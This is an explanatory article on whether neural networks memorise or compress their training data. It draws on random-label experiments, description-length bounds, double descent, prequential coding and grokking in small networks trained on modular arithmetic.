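# Memorisation, compression and understanding in neural networks: what sparse and dense solutions show

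## What memorising, compressing and understanding mean for a neural network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable settings, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and produces another list, such as a score for each thing the photograph might show. A computer sets the weights by adjusting them a little at a time until the outputs match a collection of worked examples. The resulting network often answers correctly on inputs that were not in the collection. Some researchers think it does this by storing the examples and answering from the store, while others think it compresses them into patterns that also apply to new inputs. This dispute stems from another, about whether such a network understands anything. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) calls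 the argument over memorising a "proxy battle", because people who want to know whether a machine understands end up arguing about whether it memorises, which is easier to pin down.

### Weights, neurons and data

The weights belong to small units called neurons, which are arranged in layers. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple function. The most common choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a measure of error called the loss. The usual method, gradient descent, calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, moves all the weights a small step that way, and repeats.

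Researchers train a network on some of their examples, the training data, and hold back the rest, the test data, to evaluate it. A network generalises when it performs correctly on inputs that were not in the training data. It memorises when it retains information about particular training examples beyond what the general pattern in the data supplies. By these definitions, a network can do both. Infinite Faculty's *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* recounts that classical learning theory predicted a trade-off, because a function flexible enough to pass through any set of points will usually be wrong between them. Large networks have that flexibility and still generalise.

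A small arithmetic task illustrates the difference. The task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and find the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For 57 and 80, the sum is 137, so the answer is 24. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such pairs. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network on 30% of them, about 3,830 pairs, and tested it on the rest. The network fitted the training pairs early but got the others right only much later, a delay known as grokking.

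### The two accounts at full strength

The storage account has a theorem behind it. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, compared trained networks with kernel machines, an older kind of program that keeps its training examples, measures how similar a new input is to each of them, and adds up their contributions. In symbols the output is

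y = Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b,

where x is the new input, the xᵢ are the training examples, K is the measure of similarity (the kernel), and aᵢ sets how much example i counts. Domingos proved that if the training steps are small enough, every model trained by gradient descent has an output of this form.

In the proof, each training example changes the weights at every step. The change from example i also shifts the output for x, and the shift is large when the same weights affect both outputs in the same way. The final output is therefore the untrained network's output (the b in the formula) plus the sum of the shifts from each training example. The kernel is this overlap between x and xᵢ, added up over training. Domingos concluded that a network's weights are training examples laid on top of one another, and doubted the common claim that networks discover new representations.

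Real training uses random batches of data and steps of finite size. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends the result to those conditions and to Adam, a widely used training method. The extended result describes the output averaged over the randomness of training, with an error that shrinks as the steps get smaller. It assumes smooth functions, which excludes ReLU.

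The theorem applies both to a network that has mastered modular addition and to one that guesses on every unseen pair, so it doesn't show whether a network has learned a rule. The aᵢ also depend on the new input, unlike in an ordinary kernel machine, and K comes from the training run. The similarity measure could therefore encode a rule without changing the form of the formula.

The compression account starts from an idea that Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, treats as fundamental to all learning from data: any regularity in the data allows a shorter description of them, so the more a learner can compress the data, the more it has learned. On this account, a network that has found the regularity no longer needs the examples. Freeborn infers that the accounts differ in how much a network must store. A memoriser must store more as the number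 of examples grows, whereas the amount a rule-finder must store depends on how complicated the rule is. The best evidence for the compression account comes from networks small enough for researchers to read the rule out of the weights, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition.

### Lookup tables and nearest neighbours

The simplest memoriser is a lookup table, a list of stored input-output pairs with no rule for inputs that are not on it. *Learning and Memorization* (Chatterjee, 2018) explains why a table fails at telling handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 in black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels. A full table needs 2⁷⁸⁴ rows, one for every possible image, and the training data fill at most 60,000 of them. The row for a new image is almost certainly empty, so its label has to be guessed. In the modular task, about 8,900 of the 12,769 rows are empty, and a guess has a 1 in 113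 chance of being right.

The nearest-neighbour method extends the table to new inputs by giving each one the answer of the most similar stored input. On Chatterjee's digits, with similarity measured pixel by pixel, it was right on 97% of unseen images, compared with 98% for a convolutional network, the standard design for images. So a program that only stores examples and compares new inputs with them can generalise well. On a similar two-way task with small colour photographs, the same method reached 63% and the convolutional network 71%. Two photographs of dogs may share far fewer pixels than two pictures of the same digit.

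Chatterjee then built a network without the similarity measure, using small lookup tables that each read a handful of randomly chosen outputs from the previous layer. With 12 inputs per table, the network classified 90% of unseen digits correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The same input patterns recur often in a small table, so training fills most of its rows. With 16 inputs per table, the network fitted its training images perfectly but classified only 66% of new ones correctly.

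A bad similarity rule lowers accuracy much more in modular addition. The stored pairs that look most like (57, 80) share one of its numbers, such as (57, 79), which gives 23, and (12, 80), which gives 92. Both answers are wrong, as every such neighbour's must be, because changing only one number always changes the remainder. Nearest neighbour with this rule scores close to zero, which is worse than guessing. A better rule would treat (80, 57) as the same pair as (57, 80). With 30% of the pairs stored, it would answer roughly 30% of the unseen ones correctly.

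Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) found something like this in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, where they trained small networks on addition and on division of this kind. Before the addition network had learned the full rule, its score on unseen pairs matched the share of those pairs that appeared in the training data with the two numbers swapped. The division network, for which order matters, scored near zero at the same stage. Merrill and colleagues concluded that the addition network was already not strictly memorising. A defender of the storage account could equally call it a lookup table with one good similarity rule.

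Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, went further and used an actual kernel machine, which keeps its training examples by design. Their procedure fits the machine to the training pairs, measures which combinations of input numbers most affect its output, rescales the inputs to emphasise those combinations, and fits again. On arithmetic modulo 61, the machine got every training pair right in every round. Its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed near zero for about the first eight rounds, then rose rapidly to 100%. Only the measure of similarity had changed, taking on a regular striped structure suited to modular arithmetic. Mallinar and colleagues gave theoretical evidence that a kernel machine with such a measure carries out the same algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in a neural network.

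That machine both stores its data and has found the rule. In *DNN or k-NN*, Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018) found that networks behave like nearest-neighbour methods on new data when they generalise, and stop doing so when they overfit, so resemblance to nearest neighbour doesn't prove that a network is merely memorising. A better way to compare the accounts is to ask how much information it takes to write down everything the answers depend on, including the similarity rule.

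### Description length

The description length of a set of data D, given a model M, is

L(M) + L(D|M),

the number of bits needed to state the model plus the number needed to state the data once the model is known. A bit is one yes-or-no choice. The second term is small when the model predicts well, because only its errors remain to be listed. Grünwald's simplest illustration uses strings of 10,000 zeros and ones. If the string is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, a one-line program prints it. If it records 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, then almost certainly nothing much shorter than the string itself will do.

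In the modular task, each answer is one of 113 possibilities and takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits, so the full table of 12,769 answers takes about 87,000 bits. Someone who notices that order does not matter can keep only 6,441 entries, which take about 44,000 bits, plus a brief instruction. Someone who knows the rule can write a program of about fifty characters that prints the whole table. At eight bits a character, the program takes roughly 400 bits, and L(D|M) is zero because it makes no mistakes. If 100 of the answers in the data are wrong, the program still helps, but it must come with a list of exceptions, which takes about 14 bits to locate each wrong entry and 7 to give its value. The total rises to about 2,400 bits. For a table of random answers, no program would help, and the total would stay at about 87,000 bits.

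This kind of compression is lossless, meaning it gives back every entry, including the exceptions. The writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web, a lossy compression that discards detail. Computational Complexity's *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023) proposed a different picture, in which training removes the randomness from human writing, as a factory removes water from orange juice, and the program adds fresh randomness when it produces text. In this picture, the system keeps M and discards the part of D that M does not predict.

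A string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints the string and then halts. Grünwald notes two obstacles to using it. No computer program can find the shortest program for every string, so a figure like 400 bits is only an upper limit. The complexity also depends on the programming language, but the difference between any two general-purpose languages never exceeds a fixed constant, which matters little when the data are long.

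A short program that fits enough training pairs will probably also be right on most unseen inputs, because there are few short programs and a bad one is unlikely to fit every pair by chance. If a program gets at least a share e of all the pairs wrong, the chance that it gets n randomly chosen training pairs right is at most (1 − e)ⁿ. There are fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹ programs of k bits or less, so the chance that at least one of them is this inaccurate and still fits the training pairs is below 2ᵏ⁺¹(1 − e)ⁿ. For programs of up to 376 bits (47 characters), 3,830 training pairs and an error rate of 7%, this comes to less than one in ten million. If a program this short fits all the training pairs, it is therefore almost certain to be right on more than 93% of the full table. A stored list of the training answers takes about 26,000 bits, and at that length the formula gives no guarantee.

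To apply this to a network, we have to decide what to count. The network that Nanda and colleagues trained has roughly 226,000 weights. At 32 bits each, they take up over seven million bits, about eighty times as many as the table the network is supposed to have compressed. But many different settings of the weights give the same function, and stating that function doesn't require full 32-bit precision. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) therefore defines the description length of a network's function as the length of the shortest code that produces it.

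That shortest code is hard to find, so Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measure something easier in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* Suppose a sender and a receiver share the inputs, the untrained network and the training procedure. The sender transmits the correct labels in blocks, coding each block using a network trained on the earlier ones. Labels that the network already predicts take almost no bits to send. At the end the receiver can train the same final network without having been sent any weights. The number of extra bits used, compared with coding all the labels under the final network, estimates how much the network had to absorb. On two standard sets of photographs, this estimate correlated with the generalisation error at above 0.9. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still dispute whether short descriptions explain why very large networks generalise. Infinite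 Faculty notes that guarantees based on compression still tend to favour networks with fewer weights, although larger ones generalise better in practice.

### Measuring memorisation, and what "sparse" counts

Studies measure memorisation in at least three ways.

- Researchers can assign the training labels at random, which removes any pattern, so that a network can fit them only by memorising, as *Memorization in image classification* (2026) explains.
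- They can compare a network's accuracy on an example when that example was in the training data with its accuracy when it was not, the definition that *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates.
- They can count the bits that a network holds about its training data beyond what the source of the data would supply, following a definition that *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (2025) surveys.

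These definitions can give different results. Chatterjee's nearest-neighbour program stores a full copy of every training image, but it hardly memorises if the test is whether removing an image changes the program's answer on that image. It is right on 100% of the images it has stored and 97% of those it has not, so removing an image changes the answer only about 3% of the time.

Another proposed sign is the network's internal structure. The idea is that a network stores rules in sparse structures, which use few of the available parts, and memorised data in dense ones, which use many. These parts differ from study to study.

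- **Weights.** *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained so that the vast majority of weights are exactly zero. The circuits in them, meaning the groups of weights and neurons that carry out one identifiable task, were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same loss. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports readable explanations for up to 20–30% of the high-impact weights that remain, against 0–3% in dense models.
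- **Neurons.** Merrill and colleagues remove the neurons with the smallest incoming weights for as long as every prediction stays the same, and count those left.
- **Neurons active on one input.** In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) an average input switched on 3.0% of the relevant neurons in the language model T5-Base and 6.3% in the image model ViT-B16. Newer language models use functions that rarely give an exact zero, but *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) notes that most of their activity is still negligible on any one input.
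- **Frequencies.** The modular-addition network turns numbers into waves, and of 56 possible frequencies it relies on five.

A network can be sparse by one measure and dense by another. For example, a network that uses few frequencies usually needs many nonzero weights, because a sum of even five waves is nonzero almost everywhere. A network that is just a lookup table can also have the sparsest possible activity. If it has one neuron for each training example, and each neuron responds only to its own example, then only one neuron is active at a time.

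### Three separate questions

Test data can show whether a network generalises, at least for inputs of the kind tested. Test scores alone do not show whether it generalises by compressing, since the nearest-neighbour program does very well on digits while storing every image it was given. Evidence about compression has to come from description lengths or from examining how the network reaches its answers. Whether generalising by compressing amounts to understanding what the network is computing depends on what we mean by understanding, and philosophers disagree about that.

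Freeborn defines understanding as having an internal model that follows real regularities in its subject and yields predictions from them. Compression is necessary for this but not sufficient. For example, if most of the cows in its training photographs happen to stand on grass, an image classifier may compress the data a great deal by relying on backgrounds. The link between cows and grass is a coincidence, so the classifier will fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Freeborn calls this definition deliberately thin. It doesn't require any grasp of causes, which other philosophers consider central to understanding.

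## Image classifiers that can also learn random labels

The modern form of the dispute began with *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016). They took networks that classify images well and trained them again on the same images with random labels, and the networks learned the random labels too.

The experiments used two standard image collections. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all small colour photographs in ten classes such as frogs and ships. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The main experiment replaced every training label with a random one, so a frog might be labelled as a ship throughout training. The training settings stayed the same. The results below are for CIFAR-10, with no extra measures against overfitting.

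| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three plain hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One plain hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

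On ImageNet, an Inception network trained on random labels fitted 95.2% of more than a million of them, then scored 0.11% on test images, where guessing scores 0.1%. When trained on the true labels, it scored 59.8% on test images.

Zhang and colleagues also shuffled the pixels, first in the same way for every image and then differently for each one, and finally replaced the images with random noise. The networks still fitted the training data. They began to fit the noise sooner than they did real images with random labels, perhaps because noise images differ from one another more than real images of the same class do.

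A short proof shows that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons can fit any labels for n examples, with d input numbers each, using only 2n + d weights. The construction assigns each image a different position on a line. Neuron 1 switches on just before the first image, neuron 2 just before the second, and so on, so each neuron affects only its own image and the ones after it. Setting the output weights in order then gives each image its assigned label without changing the outputs for earlier images. CIFAR-10 images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels have 2,352 input numbers, so about 102,000 weights are enough, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table.

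### What the experiment rules out

The small Inception network gets 86% of test images right when trained on true labels and 10% when trained on random ones, with the same number of weights. Its weight count therefore cannot explain why it generalises, and neither can its architecture or its training method alone. Zhang and colleagues also ruled out some classical measures of complexity, such as Rademacher complexity, which is how well a family of functions can fit random labels. For these networks it is close to its maximum, so the guarantees based on it are useless. As Infinite Faculty points out, this doesn't contradict the classical theory, because its guarantees are upper limits on the error, and for these networks the limits are far too loose.

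Techniques meant to limit overfitting don't explain the difference either. The small Inception network generalised without them, reaching 85.8% test accuracy. Training on randomly cropped images and penalising large weights raised that to 89.1%.

A network with few weights can still generalise badly. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks*, studied networks built to fit N training examples with as few weights as possible, which is roughly √N. They proved that for almost any source of data, some network of this size fits the training examples but generalises badly. Such a network has few weights but is not small in total bits, since storing 50,000 random yes-or-no labels in a few hundred weights takes a hundred bits or more per weight.

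The random-label experiment measures what a network can store when there is no pattern to find. It doesn't show that networks memorise when the labels are true, because a network that could store all its labels might still use a pattern when the data contain one.

### How networks treat real labels differently

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) tested whether networks learn real data the way they learn noise. If a network stored each example separately, every example should be about equally hard to learn. They trained a network from 100 random starting points, for a single pass through the data each time. With real data, the network got many images right nearly every time and many others wrong nearly every time. With noise in place of the images, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce.

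Training times were consistent with this. Larger sets always took longer to fit, but the increase was much steeper when the set contained noise. We would expect this if a new photograph of a frog partly repeats what the network has learned from earlier ones, while each noise image has to be stored separately.

Arpit and colleagues then randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels. Accuracy on new images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, then fell as it fitted the wrong ones. Over the same period, more images ended up so close to a boundary between classes that a change too small to see would alter the network's answer. The network had learned a simpler function first and a more complicated one later, though on some other tasks networks can fit wrong labels first. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, made random labels much harder to fit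 but barely affected accuracy on real data.

These results show that networks do more than memorise when they train on real data, though they may still memorise some of it. When Arpit and colleagues measured how strongly each example influenced training, nearly every noise example had a strong influence, and so did a minority of the real examples.

### Recovering the pattern after memorisation

A network trained on mostly wrong labels scores badly on new images. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2025) tests whether fitting the wrong labels destroys whatever general pattern the network had learned. It uses a probe, a simple classifier applied to a hidden layer's output. For each class, the probe collects the layer's outputs for all training images with that label, right or wrong, and finds the directions in which those outputs vary most.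 It then assigns a new image to the class whose directions form the smallest angle with the image's own output.

In one test they redrew 80% of the labels at random, which made about 72% of them wrong, since some draws returned the original label. On handwritten digits, the network got 34% of test images right, and the probe on its later layers got more than 80%. On small pictures of clothing, the network got 25% and the probe about 75%. The probe beat the network in every combination they tried with partly random labels, except a deeper network with 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels redrawn.

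The probe was not given the true labels, but the wrong labels still contained a signal. Among the images labelled "7", about 28% really were sevens, while each of the other nine digits made up about 8%. A method that summarises the whole group can pick out the sevens, whereas the network had gone on to fit each label individually. When Ketha and Ramaswamy redrew all the labels, that signal disappeared, and the probe did well only if they gave it the true labels after training. It then reached 95% on digits, but the pattern came from those labels, and the network had only kept the digits distinguishable.

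Some of the probe's success also comes from the images rather than from training. In a follow-up, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) applied the probe to networks with random, untrained weights and found accuracy well above chance. When many labels were wrong, the probe applied to some early layers of the deeper network before training beat the best accuracy the network itself ever reached. For most of the other networks, though, the probe's accuracy rose along with the network's early in training and then fell less when the network began to fit the wrong labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy also wrote a linear version of the probe directly into the network's last layer, which in many cases improved accuracy on new images with no further training. So a network can store thousands of wrong labels and still hold, in its earlier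 layers, much of what it needs to classify new images correctly.

### Double descent

Under the classical trade-off, test error first falls and then rises as a model grows. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, extended this curve past the size at which a model can fit its training data exactly, where test error often falls a second time. They called this double descent. According to Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, test error peaks where models can only just fit the training set, while larger models can fit it in several ways.

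To see why that matters, suppose the right answer is 1 for every input x, and there are two training examples: x = 1 with the answer 1, and x = 1.1 with the mistaken answer 1.5.

- A model with one weight gives the same answer everywhere, and its best fit is 1.25.
- A model with two weights draws a straight line. Only one line passes through both points, −4 + 5x, and at x = 2 it gives 6.
- Now add two more weights, each of which changes the output on one training example and nowhere else. Many settings fit both points. Gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is a line of about 0.47 + 0.52x plus a correction of 0.46 for the mistaken example. At x = 2 it gives 1.5.

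The error at x = 2 rises from 0.25 to 5, then falls to 0.5. The two-weight model has to change its whole line to fit the mistake, while the four-weight model can store most of it separately.

*Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) reports that wrong labels make the peak larger in deep networks too, though the peak doesn't appear in every case. A typical demonstration, in *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024), uses CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels deliberately made wrong. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces double descent back to about three decades before the work of Belkin and colleagues, and notes that they also found it in models other than neural networks. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) adds that it generally doesn't appear when researchers scale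 up language models, possibly because common training practices suppress it.

Double descent is mainly evidence about how to measure complexity. The curve looks strange because its horizontal axis shows the number of weights. If two models fit the same data and the larger one can be described in fewer bits, it is simpler by that measure, and its lower test error would be unsurprising.

### A guarantee from short descriptions

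The compression account has a theorem to support that idea. The previous section showed that a short program which fits all its training data is probably right on most new inputs. The Occam bound extends this to models that make some training errors. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error − training error ≤ √( (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ),

where n is the number of training examples, drawn independently from the same source as future inputs, and L is the number of bits needed to describe the trained model. The code for describing models has to be fixed before anyone sees the data, and no description in it may be the beginning of another.

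The proof starts with a single model chosen in advance. The chance that its test error exceeds its training error by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²), much as a long run of coin tosses rarely strays far from half heads. Next, we allow each possible model a chance of failure of δ × 2^(−L), which is smaller for models with longer descriptions. Because no description is the beginning of another, the numbers 2^(−L) add up to no more than 1, so the total chance of failure is at most δ. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δ × 2^(−L) and solving for ε gives the formula.

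With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and δ = 0.05, a model that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a gap of at most about 0.08, or 8 percentage points. At 10,000 bits the limit is about 0.26. A network with a million weights at 32 bits each takes 32 million bits, and the formula gives a limit of about 15. Since no error rate can exceed 1, this limit guarantees nothing, and researchers call such a bound vacuous.

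The formula also gives the right result for the random-label experiment. A random choice among ten classes takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so 50,000 of them take about 166,000 bits, and almost no set of random labels can be described in fewer. Any network that reproduces them all must therefore take at least about that many bits, which puts the limit at 1.07. The bound is only informative for networks that fit their data with fewer bits, which requires a pattern in the data.

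### Bounds for trained networks

A useful guarantee for an actual network requires a short description of it. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, started training from a random network and let its weights move only in a small number of fixed random directions. Anyone can regenerate the starting network and the directions from a short recipe, so the description only has to record how far the weights move in each direction. They rounded those distances to a few allowed values and used shorter codes for the common ones. The description of their best digit classifier took 0.38 kilobytes. With a tighter variant of the formula above, they obtained these limits on test error, at 95% confidence.

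| Images | Error from guessing | Guaranteed error limit | Limit when starting from a network trained on other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 90% | 12% | 9% |
| Clothing | 90% | 33% | 28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 58% | 35% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 99% | 95% | 81% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 94% | not applicable |

When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the labels of CIFAR-10, every upper limit on error rose to 100%. When they shuffled the pixels instead, convolutional networks, which are designed to use the arrangement of pixels in an image, became much harder to compress. Fully connected networks, which ignore that arrangement, were no harder to compress. These results match the direction in which the compression account predicts description length will change.

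The guaranteed limits on error are still far above actual error rates. The limit for CIFAR-10 is 58%, while the small Inception network of Zhang and colleagues misclassifies about 11% of images. The limits also apply only to the specially compressed networks, and they share the tendency mentioned earlier to favour networks with fewer weights. Using part of the training data to choose the code can lower the CIFAR-10 limit to 17%, but Lotfi and colleagues argue that this amounts to checking an already trained network on held-out images.

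*Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) objects that even a tight bound does not necessarily explain why a network generalises. It points out that the complexity term in these bounds stays almost flat as the training set grows, although more data should make learning easier. A defender of compression could reply that the length of a rule doesn't depend on how many examples someone has seen, so the term should stay flat. The paper's other objection is harder to answer. A bound that accepts many training errors in exchange for a short description may tell us more about the compression method than about the original network, which made almost no training errors.

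For language models, *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first useful limits, for models with up to about 800 million weights. Those models had to be compressed so heavily that they wrote ungrammatical text, according to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024). That paper counted each token (a word or piece of a word) as a data point, instead of each document, and extended the limits to models with 70 billion weights.

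### Coding the labels instead of the weights

All these methods describe the finished weights, whereas prequential coding, the message between sender and receiver from the previous section, describes the labels. It uses the standard fact that if a model gives the correct label probability p, that label takes log₂(1/p) bits to send. Yang and colleagues applied this to CIFAR-10 as follows.

1. Divide the training images into 40 blocks, each larger than the one before.
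2. Send the labels of block 1 with no model, at log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits each.
3. Train the network on block 1. Use its predictions to send block 2, and add up the cost.
4. Train on blocks 1 and 2, send block 3, and continue to the end. The total is the prequential code length.
5. Train a final network on everything, and calculate what all the labels would have cost with its predictions.
6. Subtract the result of step 5 from the total in step 4. The difference is the regret.

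A made-up example shows how the regret depends on whether the labels can be learned. Suppose there are three blocks of 1,000, 9,000 and 40,000 images, and that each label takes 3.3 bits to encode in the first block, 2 in the second and 1 in the third, as the network improves. The total is about 61,000 bits. If the final network fits nearly everything, the bit count in step 5 is close to zero and the regret is about 61,000 bits. With random labels, the network never gets better at predicting the next block, so each of the 50,000 labels takes at least 3.3 bits. The final network still fits them, and the regret is at least 166,000 bits.

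Yang and colleagues computed the regret for 540 CIFAR-10 networks, which differed in depth, dropout and other settings, and for 99 CIFAR-100 networks. The correlation above 0.9 mentioned earlier is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which gives the highest figure. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.92, while two correlations based only on rank order were 0.88 and about 0.68. A more direct estimate of how much information the weights hold about the training set had a correlation of only 0.25 with the gap in loss and 0.08 with the gap in error on CIFAR-10.

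The correlation is less surprising given how the regret is calculated. In steps 3 and 4, each network predicts labels it has not yet seen, so the prequential total measures cumulative performance on new data. Step 5 measures performance on data the final network has seen. The difference between the two is close to a generalisation gap summed over training, so we would expect it to track the gap at the end. The study also compared networks with different settings, and a setting such as dropout could lower both the regret and the gap without one causing the other.

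Yang and colleagues have a theorem that connects the regret to compression. On average, the regret is at least the description length of the trained weights, measured by how surprising those weights would be to someone who knew the inputs and the training method. The theorem requires a condition that fails under strong memorisation, when the training labels can be almost fully recovered from the weights, and this is the case where a reliable measure would be most useful.

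Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, regard this kind of subtraction as a heuristic, because it doesn't produce a message that someone could decode to get the network alone. Their alternative doesn't encode the exact training data. A student network generates candidate training examples from its own predictions, and a teacher network, trained on real data, picks one. The receiver has the same student and the same random numbers, so it can regenerate the candidates and needs only the teacher's choice. Sending that choice takes almost no bits when student and teacher agree. The total message length therefore grows with what the student learns from the teacher, not with the number of weights or the randomness of the data.

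With this code, larger language models took fewer bits than smaller ones that performed equally well, which reverses the pattern in the bounds of Lotfi and colleagues. The code also gave the tightest guarantees so far for language models with billions of weights. For language models the bound has a different form and depends mainly on C, roughly the model's description length divided by the number of training tokens. Qiu and colleagues report about one bit per weight for models trained on 20 tokens per weight, which makes C about 0.035. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the loss on new text can then exceed the training loss by about 0.64, plus a term for how much the loss varies. For comparison, guessing gives a loss of 10.8. The guarantee became tighter as models grew. When a model was trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the guarantee was tightest after about one pass and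 then loosened, as expected if the model had started to memorise. The guarantee covers only the student, not the teacher that learned from the real data.

### Compressed weights and compressed representations

Another line of research, based on the information bottleneck from information theory, looks for compression instead in the representation of an input, meaning the activity that the input produces in a hidden layer. A network compresses in this sense if its representation Z keeps few bits of information about the input X, written I(X;Z), while still allowing the right answer.

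A network can compress its representations without compressing its weights. Its encoder, the part that turns inputs into representations, could be a lookup table that matches each training image to a stored label. With ten equally common classes, the table's output would hold at most 3.3 bits about the image. I(X;Z) would be the same for a perfect classifier that had learned what frogs look like and output only the class. Yet the table takes about 166,000 bits to store if the labels are random. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work by Hafez-Kolahi and others, who constructed an encoder of this kind that memorises its training set and still appears compressed.

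The failure arises because the original theory assumes the encoder is chosen in advance, but training makes it depend on the data. The remedy is to add a second term for how much information the encoder holds about the training set. Yang and colleagues proved that the description length of the weights is an upper limit on this term. In their CIFAR-10 comparison, the average of I(X;Z) over the layers had a correlation of only 0.21 with the gap in loss, while a measure that included the encoder reached 0.84. Compact activity in a network therefore does not show that the network has compressed its training data.

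### Other explanations of generalisation

The Occam bound describes what follows if training produces a model with a short description, but it doesn't explain why training would produce one when the same network could have stored its labels. Researchers have proposed several explanations.

One explanation is that networks favour simple functions. Infinite Faculty describes work by Valle Pérez and collaborators, who found that random weights are exponentially more likely to produce a simple function than a complicated one. Gradient descent may add to this preference. A pattern shared by thousands of images pushes the weights the same way each time one of them comes up, while a single odd label pushes them only when its own image does, so the network learns the pattern faster. This fits what Arpit and colleagues observed. But simple functions don't always generalise better, and it is sometimes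 unclear which of two functions is simpler. Zhang and colleagues found an example of this in kernel machines that fitted handwritten digits exactly. Preprocessing the images halved the test error, from 1.2% to 0.6%, but the size of the solution, a common measure of its complexity, rose from about 220 to 390.

A related proposal is that neural networks have soft inductive biases. A hard bias rules out complicated functions altogether, for instance by allowing only straight lines, whereas a soft bias allows every function but favours simple ones when they fit the data equally well. A network with a soft bias can therefore still learn a complicated function if the data require it. This fits the compression account, because the code in the Occam bound can also describe any model but needs more bits for complicated ones.

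Benign overfitting is more of a rival idea. A model overfits benignly when it memorises errors in its training data with little harm to its predictions elsewhere, as the four-weight model did in the toy example. Infinite Faculty adds that memorising can also improve predictions. A penguin is so unlike other birds that a network may do better to store it as an exception than to change its general pattern to fit it.

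The Occam bound is very loose for networks that memorise wrong labels. Suppose 10% of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels are wrong, and a network memorises all of them while classifying every new image correctly. Its description must include a list of 5,000 exceptions, which takes about 39,000 bits, and the bound then allows a gap of 52 percentage points between training and test error. If 10% of the test labels are also wrong, the actual gap is 10 points. The bound grows with each stored label as if that label might affect the answer on any new image, but these exceptions affect only the images they belong to.

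## Small networks that memorise modular arithmetic, then learn the rule

The rule for modular arithmetic fits on one line, so researchers can look for it inside a trained network and see when in training it appears. They can't do this with image classification, because nobody can write down the rule that separates photographs of frogs from photographs of ships.

### Generalisation that arrives late

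In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to fill in tables such as division modulo 97, where a ÷ b means the number c for which b × c leaves the remainder a when divided by 97. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The networks were transformers, the design used in language models. A transformer combines ordinary layers of neurons with attention layers, which bring together information from different positions in the input.

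A network trained on half of a modular division table fitted nearly all of that half in under 1,000 training steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely changed for 100,000 steps and took almost a million to catch up. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), the researchers discovered this delay by accident, after training a small network for far longer than usual.

The delay before generalising depended on the amount of training data. On a table of ways to rearrange five objects, with 25–30% of the entries as training data, removing another 1% lengthened the median time to generalise by 40–50% but did not lengthen the time needed to fit the training data. With larger training sets, accuracy on seen and unseen equations rose closer together in time. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, helped more than any other technique tested, and more than halved the data needed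 compared with most of them.

On some tables the networks didn't generalise. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they fitted their training equations but didn't learn to solve the rest in the time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table. Continuing to train after a perfect fit therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will find a rule.

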